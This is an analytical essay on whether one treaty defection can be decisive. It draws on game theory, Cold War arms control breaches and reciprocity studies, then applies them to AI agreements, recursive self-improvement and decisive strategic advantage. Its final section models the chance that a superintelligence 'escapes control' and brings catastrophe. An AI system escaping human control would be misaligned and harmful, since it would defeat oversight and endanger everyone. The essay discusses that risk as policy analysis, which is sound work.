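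In trade agreements, governments can cut a tariff a little at a time and restore it if a partner cheats. Since the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, they have phased in new cuts over several years. Even a government that cheated near the end of such a schedule could rarely do its partner lasting harm.

Small steps can also help an aggressor. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers disputes over things like territory that can make the state holding them stronger. If each slice of territory adds only a little strength, the weaker state may prefer to give up one slice after another instead of fighting. It would tolerate each loss because, as Powell (1996) argues, states don't use force when they would likely lose more by fighting than they would gain. A state that would lose 15 points in a war won't fight over a slice worth 10, but ten such slices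 are worth 100. To stop this, the defender must treat a small breach as a sign of what will follow and respond more strongly than the breach alone would justify.

### When a technology can't be divided

Dividing an agreement into smaller steps protects the parties only if it makes a decisive breach less likely or less valuable. In the earlier illustration with W = 100, Ann cooperated as long as q, the probability that cheating is decisive, was at most 0.19. Suppose this probability is 0.3 for cheating on a whole agreement. If dividing the agreement into ten stages lowers it to 0.03 for each stage, Ann has no reason to cheat at any single stage, but the division doesn't help if cheating on one stage still gives her a 0.3 chance of winning.

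Some weapons have a threshold of this kind. A state with only half the enriched uranium it needs for a bomb can't build one. The last part of the work can also be the fastest. A state that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a final step that looks small on a schedule may be the most dangerous one.

Disarmament can become more dangerous as it proceeds, even if the parties give up their weapons in equal stages. When two states have 1,000 warheads each, hiding ten changes very little. If both have promised to give up their last warhead, a state that hides ten may be the only nuclear power. Ann and Ben could make the last steps of their exchange of goods almost worthless, but in disarmament the value of cheating rises towards the end.

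Knowledge is also difficult to exchange in stages. A state that learns how to build a weapon can't give the knowledge back if the agreement fails, and it may need only one missing idea to complete the design. Gradual exchange requires each side to check that the other has completed its step before taking the next one itself. If a laboratory can complete several stages in secret, the agreed schedule does not limit how much its government can gain from one defection.

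The parties could in principle hold a lottery for something they can't divide. Powell observed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a lottery with the same odds as a war would spare both sides the cost of fighting, so indivisibility alone doesn't explain why they fight. But the loser would still have to accept the result, and if the prize gave the winner lasting military superiority, the loser would have a strong reason to fight before handing it over.

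If the parties can't make the prize smaller, they can try to ensure that the victim of a breach can still retaliate. Jervis warns that a state can't safely do this by becoming much stronger than everyone else, because it would then lose little if cooperation broke down, and others would have few ways to hold it to its promises. He prefers protection that a state can't use to threaten others, such as the submarine missiles of the 1970s.

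## What treaty violations have done to cooperation between states

During most of the Cold War, each superpower had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, so neither could make itself safe from retaliation by cheating on a treaty. This was similar to the protection that Jervis recommends. Treaty violations from that period are therefore a good test of whether one defection starts a cycle of retaliation, but we can learn less from them about defections that leave the other side unable to retaliate.

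### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Inspection was the main obstacle. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons. No treaty required the pause, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing if it gave notice.

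On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it exploded a 150-kiloton device in the atmosphere. American officials had already worried that it was testing in secret, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, but they learned of the resumption from a Soviet broadcast. They estimated that the Soviets had been organising the tests since the spring and working on the designs since 1958, according to a record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, which would have given the Soviets a head start.

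President Kennedy retaliated in stages. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September but kept the offer open until 9 September, according to a statement published by the American Presidency Project. The first of these tests, on 15 September, released no fallout. He did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

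In August 1963, less than two years after the breach, the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public alarm about fallout for the agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both sides, so it is hard to say how much the alarm about fallout contributed on its own. The treaty avoided the dispute over inspection by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that underground testing then became routine and helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

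Soviet leaders almost certainly expected the United States to retaliate. Either they thought a series of tests was worth the retaliation, or they expected the moratorium to collapse anyway. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe pressure on both sides to resume testing, which fits the second explanation.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

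The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the superpowers dropped both provisions from the final text. Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed. The Soviet Union was in breach from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975.

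The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large military test site, according to the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Western governments grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Better evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. His account led American and British leaders to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001).

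Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia remains a party to the treaty, but outsiders have never been able to confirm that it ended the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas, who call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and say that nobody outside knows what has happened in three military facilities since 1992.

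The treaty's survival is weak evidence for reciprocity. For fourteen years, the United States could not retaliate against a programme it could not prove existed. When it found out, it had little wish to retaliate in kind, because President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the country relied on nuclear weapons instead. The programme was dangerous, but it was not a decisive defection, since it could not have destroyed the American nuclear arsenal.

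American deception may also have encouraged the Soviet programme. Before 1972, American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false information about the United States' weapons work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty on such a scale.

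### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that each superpower would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A large radar deep inside a country could help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the country's borders, facing outwards. In July 1983, an American satellite photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

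Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and they accused the United States of breaking the treaty with a radar of its own in Greenland. The United States continued to observe the treaty but refused to conclude a new one on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the station. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported a Soviet offer to take the radar down if the United States promised to keep to the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Soviets stopped construction in October 1988 and proposed turning the site into a space research centre, which the United States also rejected.

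In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He called it a blunder that had endangered the treaty and made Washington wary of further agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Soviets began dismantling the radar in 1990, and the superpowers signed the strategic arms treaty in 1991. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against missiles from states such as North Korea.

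The United States had years to respond, because a radar takes a long time to build and is useless until it is finished. Gorbachev also wanted the new treaty badly, as Arms Control Wonk (2019) notes, and he could blame the radar on his predecessors. American pressure might have achieved much less with a leader who did not want an agreement or could not admit a mistake.

### The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

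The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. They inspected each other's sites to check compliance until 2001.

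In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia denied it and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles, a complaint the United States did not accept. In 2017, the United States began research on a missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile was not tested or produced. In December 2018, it gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in February 2019 both countries suspended the treaty. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and the United States tested a previously banned type of missile sixteen days later. Russia offered not to deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it declared that it no longer considered itself bound by that offer.

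The two governments thus went from a dispute over one missile to having no limits. But retaliation only partly explains the collapse, because both had other reasons to leave. Russia had threatened to withdraw over American missile defences in 2007, seven years before the public accusation. China had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned for the other two. Cameron (2019), in *The U.S. officially withdrew from the INF Treaty*, lists China among the considerations behind the American withdrawal. If both sides had come to prefer being free to build these missiles over mutual restraint, they were in Deadlock, and no threat of retaliation could have saved the treaty.

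### Nuclear restraint since New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The United States then withheld its own data but also kept to the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department later judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, but only by a small number.

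Both governments had therefore responded to a defection on verification without abandoning the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons, but they did not renew those limits. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted the offer, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new one instead. Six days later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did.

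Lavrov's promise resembles tit-for-tat, but without inspections a small breach would be hard to confirm. It could also grow quickly, because both countries could load spare warheads onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead.

Talks have not filled the gap. In October 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no bilateral dialogue on strategic weapons (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control negotiations (Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China still refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

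Restraint on nuclear testing has also lasted without a treaty in force, and for longer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but the United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, and neither the United States nor Russia responded by testing.

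In October 2025, Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Putin asked his officials for proposals on resuming tests. In September 2026, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia still observed its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested, according to the Russian state outlet Noticias Latam (*Amenaza directa a la moratoria*, 2026).

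The United States also alleges that China tests in secret by "decoupling", which means exploding a device inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives to make such tests easier to detect. Better detection could prevent the United States from retaliating against a test that never happened. The United States also has an unusually strong reason to be careful, because it has carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 45, and experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected a new round of testing to help other countries catch up.

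### Statistical evidence of reciprocity

Arms treaties are too few for statistics, but governments also threaten, criticise and help one another every week. Researchers turn news reports of these acts into numbers on a scale from hostile to friendly. A simple version of their method predicts how country A treats country B in a given month:

**A(t) = a + b·A(t − 1) + c·B(t − 1) + error**

The number b measures habit, or how far A keeps treating B as it did the month before, and c measures reciprocity, or how far A responds to B's treatment of it. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used a fuller version of this method in *Three-Way Street* (1990) to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. They found evidence of reciprocity, although habit also explained much of what each country did.

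The same equation shows when a hostile act will start a feud. If both countries follow it, their combined hostility shrinks each month as long as b + c is below 1. With b at 0.5 and c at 0.2, about 12 percent remains after six months. Under tit-for-tat, b is 0 and c is 1, so the hostility never fades and the two sides take turns retaliating. Governments that reciprocate only in part are therefore less likely to get stuck in a feud.

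Whether researchers find reciprocity can depend on which acts they count. David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman studied deaths in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict between 2000 and 2005 and found that Israel responded predictably to Palestinian violence, but not the reverse. In 2010, Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher also counted rocket attacks and found that both sides retaliated.

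James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) covers wars between states in the twentieth century. Morrow found that the two sides' conduct was more closely linked when both had ratified the relevant treaty. This fits the liberal argument that agreed rules make defections easier to recognise. Compliance was poor on the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can break the rules without orders.

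All of these studies measure average responses over long periods, not what happens after a first breach. Two governments may also turn hostile at the same time because of an outside event, which can look like reciprocity. A defection that defeats the other state would hardly appear in such data, because the defeated state stops responding.

### Why some breaches were repaired

| Agreement | How the other side found out | Did the violator reverse the breach? | What became of the agreement |
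|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Soviet announcement | No | Ended at once; a narrower treaty followed in 1963 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Suspicion, then a defector after 14 years | Promised to, without confirmation | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Satellite, during construction | Yes | Lasted until 2002 |
| INF Treaty | American intelligence | No, and denied it | Ended in 2019 |
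| New START (suspension of verification) | Russian announcement | No | Limits held until expiry in 2026 |

None of the five breaches was decisive. Only the breach of the moratorium ended cooperation at once, and even then a treaty followed. The INF Treaty collapsed after five years of public dispute.

Whether a treaty survived a violation seems to have depended less on the size of the breach than on what the violator still wanted from the other side. The Soviet biological weapons programme was enormous, yet the Biological Weapons Convention survived, whereas a dispute over one type of missile ended the INF Treaty. Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar to get a new treaty, but by 2019 Russia and the United States wanted little from each other that depended on the INF Treaty. China's growing arsenal had also made a two-country limit less attractive to Washington, as it later did with New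 START.

The form of the retaliation also mattered. The United States responded to the radar by withholding a future agreement, and the Soviet Union could make that agreement possible again by dismantling one radar station. If the United States had also broken the treaty, each side could have pointed to the other's violation. It also helped that the Soviet Union could visibly undo its breach, since it is much harder to prove that secret laboratory work has stopped.

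### Which agreements states sign

Five cases are weak evidence that decisive breaches are rare. If a third of all breaches were decisive, a random sample of five would still include none about 13 percent of the time. These five are also not a random sample, because governments choose which agreements to sign.

Suppose governments consider 100 possible agreements, of which 40 are dangerous, meaning that a breach would be decisive. If the governments recognise and refuse 36 of these and sign all the others, they sign 64 agreements, four of them dangerous. Someone who studied only the signed treaties would conclude that about 6 percent of agreements are dangerous, when 40 percent of those considered were.

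Research on compliance has the same problem. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted a commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments usually kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these countries differed from the rest before they accepted it, and that this explained much of the commitment's apparent effect.

Governments also design agreements to limit the damage from cheating. The United States could accept a biological weapons ban that had no inspections because it kept its nuclear weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered only tests that were easy to detect, and New START left each side with hundreds of warheads that a rival could not destroy in a first strike. The record of these treaties is therefore a poor guide to agreements where cheating would leave the victim defenceless.

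A weak state can't always refuse a dangerous agreement. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to surrender its border regions and most of its fortifications to Germany. Hitler said he had no further territorial demands in Europe. When German troops marched into Prague in March 1939, Czechoslovakia could no longer defend itself.

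## Whether one defection in advanced AI could be decisive

Some writers think a rival that secretly broke an agreement to limit AI could leave even a nuclear-armed state as defenceless as Czechoslovakia was in March 1939. They have in mind systems more capable than today's, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

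In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition to examine the case for a race. A defection can be decisive with a smaller lead if the victim can't or won't make the defector regret it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to arms control in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that any agreement between the United States and China to restrain AI would be extremely unstable because either side could break out of it too easily. He thinks the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, but that rapid technological change makes cheating as dangerous as it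 is late in disarmament, when few warheads are left. He thinks a lead of only months in AI might be decisive.

His conclusion depends on four claims:

- A modest lead grows, because AI speeds up AI research.
- The leader can turn better software into military or political dominance.
- It can do this before its rivals copy the technology, sabotage the project or stop it with threats.
- The rivals don't notice until it is too late.

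### Whether a lead would grow

Suppose two laboratories have the same chips and equally good researchers, but one starts six months earlier. If neither learns from the other, the second will stay six months behind, but the amount of progress made in six months can change. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, a six-month lead makes the first laboratory's algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency rose thirtyfold a year, the same lead would make them about 5.5 times as efficient.

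Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

**(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1**

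Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this score, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale they use. The research gain must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

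Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent per point since the first coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. That is about three-fifths of the gain that self-sustaining acceleration would require. The feedback already speeds up progress, but progress would slow if laboratories stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

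The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, which outsiders can't measure well. The next table applies the same formula to four of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their other numbers unchanged. Some estimates cover only the first stage of training, while others cover all of it.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
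|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, the present gain of 9 percent is already enough. But research effort may have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

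Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published figures on AI's role in its own research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that most of the company's code now comes from its own model. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher share. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, because a model may write a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company has reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. All these productivity gains are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues find their size hard to interpret, although the upward trend is clear.

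Models can also work alone for longer than before. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that the best models in 2024 could do tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and that by early 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. Clark writes that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours.

Speeding up one part of the work soon makes the slowest remaining part the bottleneck. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Training algorithms can have bottlenecks too. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1, and even if that process needed no compute, the total would only halve. AI progress could therefore come in spurts,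 as researchers use up the improvements that are easiest for AI to make.

Chips are another limit. By one estimate, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A laboratory with a million automated researchers but no additional chips would have plenty of ideas but would have to wait to test them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, with more waste and repetition as laboratories add agents.

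In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even without a self-sustaining acceleration, any increase in the speed of research makes each month of lead more valuable.

But AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could happen because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, whereas learning many other practical skills may require data that a laboratory doesn't have. A government with the world's best automated AI researchers might then have no comparable lead in building or using weapons.

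### Turning software into force

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because AI might produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

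At ten times the normal pace, a state would need two or three years to gain a lead as large as the coalition's. Six months would give it only five years' worth of progress. For a lead of months to be decisive, the state would need a quicker way to win. Aschenbrenner suggests this could be hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, small drones that threaten every enemy leader, or new biological weapons.

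The coalition had also built its weapons and trained its soldiers before the war began. Fearon stresses this difference in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI system might produce a very good design for a swarm of drones, but someone would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of practical details and teach the armed forces to use the drones. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of this work, but someone would have to build the robots first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe also doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, based on their study of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

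Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI lead can give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it prevents that power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI lead could do this. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

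Fearon thinks a reliable disarming strike would remain out of reach. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, with equipment that nobody could have tested together under real conditions. If a rival has 100 such weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37 percent. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent would still leave about a one in ten risk that at least one survives. The defender can make the task harder with decoys.

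This calculation would be misleading if a single failure could disable every weapon. An attacker that hacked the system carrying launch orders might block every order at once, which makes hacking a more serious threat than better missiles. Fearon replies that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks and protect orders with random codes printed on paper. He also thinks the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy its rival's weapons or overthrow the rival government before it recovered.

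Missile defence faces a similar difficulty, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as smuggling them into the attacker's cities or sending them by sea. Concern about American missile defences appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not make existing nuclear forces useless overnight. He is less convincing about how quickly a threatened state could adapt. He accepts that AI might weaken the ability of nuclear forces to retaliate as governments now arrange them, and hiding weapons in new places or redesigning a command system takes time. A state could probably protect itself if it had years to respond, but perhaps not if it had only a few months.

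Nuclear weapons also protect only the states that have them, and only against some dangers. A rival that broke an AI agreement might use its lead to dominate world markets without invading anyone. The victim could destroy the rival's cities in return, but it almost certainly wouldn't, because it would lose its own. If it had no other way to respond, the defection could be decisive even though its nuclear weapons still worked. The victim would have to limit the rival's gains by less drastic means, above all by catching up.

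### How quickly followers catch up

Public rankings suggest that the leading AI companies are close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings based on votes by people who compare models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, while the best models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time.

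The gap isn't closing steadily, though. Stanford HAI also compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 0.5 percent in August 2024 and by 3.3 percent in March 2026. These ratings come from people voting on chat answers, so they are at best a rough guide to which model would be better at AI research or at breaking into a military network.

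Such comparisons probably understate how far behind a secret programme could leave its rivals. Followers can ask a public model large numbers of questions and train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. They can't do this with a secret model. Companies may also have better models than the ones they release. Every company in the rankings is trying to get ahead, whereas a government that had kept an agreement would have held its laboratories back. It might have to bring together researchers and chips before it could begin to catch up.

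Secrecy would also slow the defector. A hidden programme couldn't sell its best models to pay for more chips, and it would have fewer people to find its mistakes. According to the rankings, companies in both the United States and China can already build systems near the frontier. A victim in either country would therefore already have much of the knowledge needed to catch up when it discovered the breach, unless the secret programme had found a method that nobody else knew.

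A victim could also steal what it needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which only the top level protects a laboratory from a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Most observers place AI companies at level two or three. In 2024, Aschenbrenner himself thought that China could easily steal American algorithms, and that a spy could explain the essential ones in an hour's call. He wanted American laboratories to improve their security greatly, but a lead that depended on that security could be lost if it failed.

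A follower that stole a trained model could close most of the gap at once if it had the chips and skills to use it. But the stolen copy would soon be out of date if research were accelerating and the leader then blocked further spying. The gap is also unlikely to be due to one missing invention. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that a system at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, the leader would have to keep its rivals far behind for some time, not merely reach a particular level first.

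### Sabotage and secrecy

A rival that couldn't catch up might try to stop the leader's project. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI seemed likely to make nuclear deterrence useless, China or Russia could see an American project as a threat to its survival. Either might attack data centres or chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. A cyberattack would be less likely to escalate than a missile strike. Aschenbrenner also expects rivals to have strong incentives to disable the leader's computers before its lead becomes permanent.

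The clearer it becomes that a project will succeed, the more reason rivals have to interfere while they still can. A leader planning a decisive defection therefore needs its advantage to arrive very suddenly or to go unrecognised until the end. A commentary by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that the winner's monopoly would last almost forever and that the logic of mutually assured destruction would no longer hold. That could be true only once rivals could no longer stop the leader.

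Katzke and Futerman think a state probably couldn't keep such a project secret because it would be so large. Aschenbrenner estimated that the biggest future computing cluster might need 100 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. A rival would notice a cluster that size long before it was finished.

But a defector might not need to build anything, because it could secretly use data centres that already serve ordinary customers. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, doubts that external signs would reveal whether a computer was doing authorised work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter, say that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Katzke and Futerman disagree, expecting a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Their view is more persuasive for a huge new facility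 than for a change in the software running in an old one. Rivals are therefore less able to detect a programme by its size if a small one is enough for a decisive lead.

### A valuable lead or a decisive one

A country can gain a great deal from developing advanced AI first without gaining a decisive lead that leaves others helpless. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the country that comes second as receiving a positive payoff, because it can still adopt the technology after the first has developed it. The leader's advantage is the difference between the two countries' gains. The leader might earn far more from AI than its rival, or use better targeting to seize disputed territory, while the rival could still defend itself, impose sanctions and resume its own research.

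Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on whether software can be converted into usable power. Even a very fast acceleration in AI research would not make a defection decisive if the rival could still protect its vital interests and catch up later. A state that could reliably disable its rival's nuclear forces might need only a small lead, because it could attack before the rival copied the technology. On present evidence, a state that breaks an AI agreement is much more likely to gain a valuable lead than a decisive one if its rival has well-protected nuclear forces. States without nuclear weapons have less reason to be confident that a rival's defection would not be decisive.

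This doesn't make an agreement safe, because a government may act on a modest chance of success. If it thought that each of the four claims had a two in three chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 0.20. That is slightly above 0.19, the highest chance that cooperation could withstand in the earlier illustration with W = 100.

This conclusion would change if AI systems repeatedly found submarines at sea or broke into isolated command networks, and defenders could not restore protection within months. Governments would probably keep such results secret. Outsiders could more easily see whether AI progress keeps accelerating at a laboratory that has stopped adding researchers and chips. Continued acceleration would show that the feedback had become self-sustaining and that a short lead could soon become a large one, but not that the leader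 could use that lead to disarm a rival.

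## Whether AI rivals would gain by defecting

Even a government sure of winning a decisive lead might regret seeking it, because it could lose control of the system it built. Katzke and Futerman point out that if a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state, one beyond human control would also threaten the state that made it. If defecting on a cooperator brings a large enough chance of disaster, its payoff (T) falls below the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does.

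### How much risk changes the game

Suppose Ann and Ben lead governments that have agreed not to build superintelligence. If both keep the agreement, each receives 0. If one of them builds it, there is a probability p that it escapes control, a catastrophe worth −9 to both. Otherwise the builder wins and receives 1, while the other loses and receives −1. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. The four payoffs are then:

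- T = (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p
- R = 0
- P = −9p, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = −(1 − p) − 9p = −1 − 8p

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Race alone (T) | Both restrain (R) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 12% | −0.2 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

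The game switches when the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, because racing alone is then worth as much as mutual restraint. If winning is a gain of W and a catastrophe is a loss of D, the switch comes at p = W/(W + D). That would be 1 percent if the loss were 99 times the gain, and 50 percent if the two were equal.

The payoff for losing doesn't affect this threshold, because a government that expects its rival to hold back doesn't expect to lose a race. Advocates of racing often stress how terrible it would be if the other side won, but that is a reason to race only if the other side is racing too.

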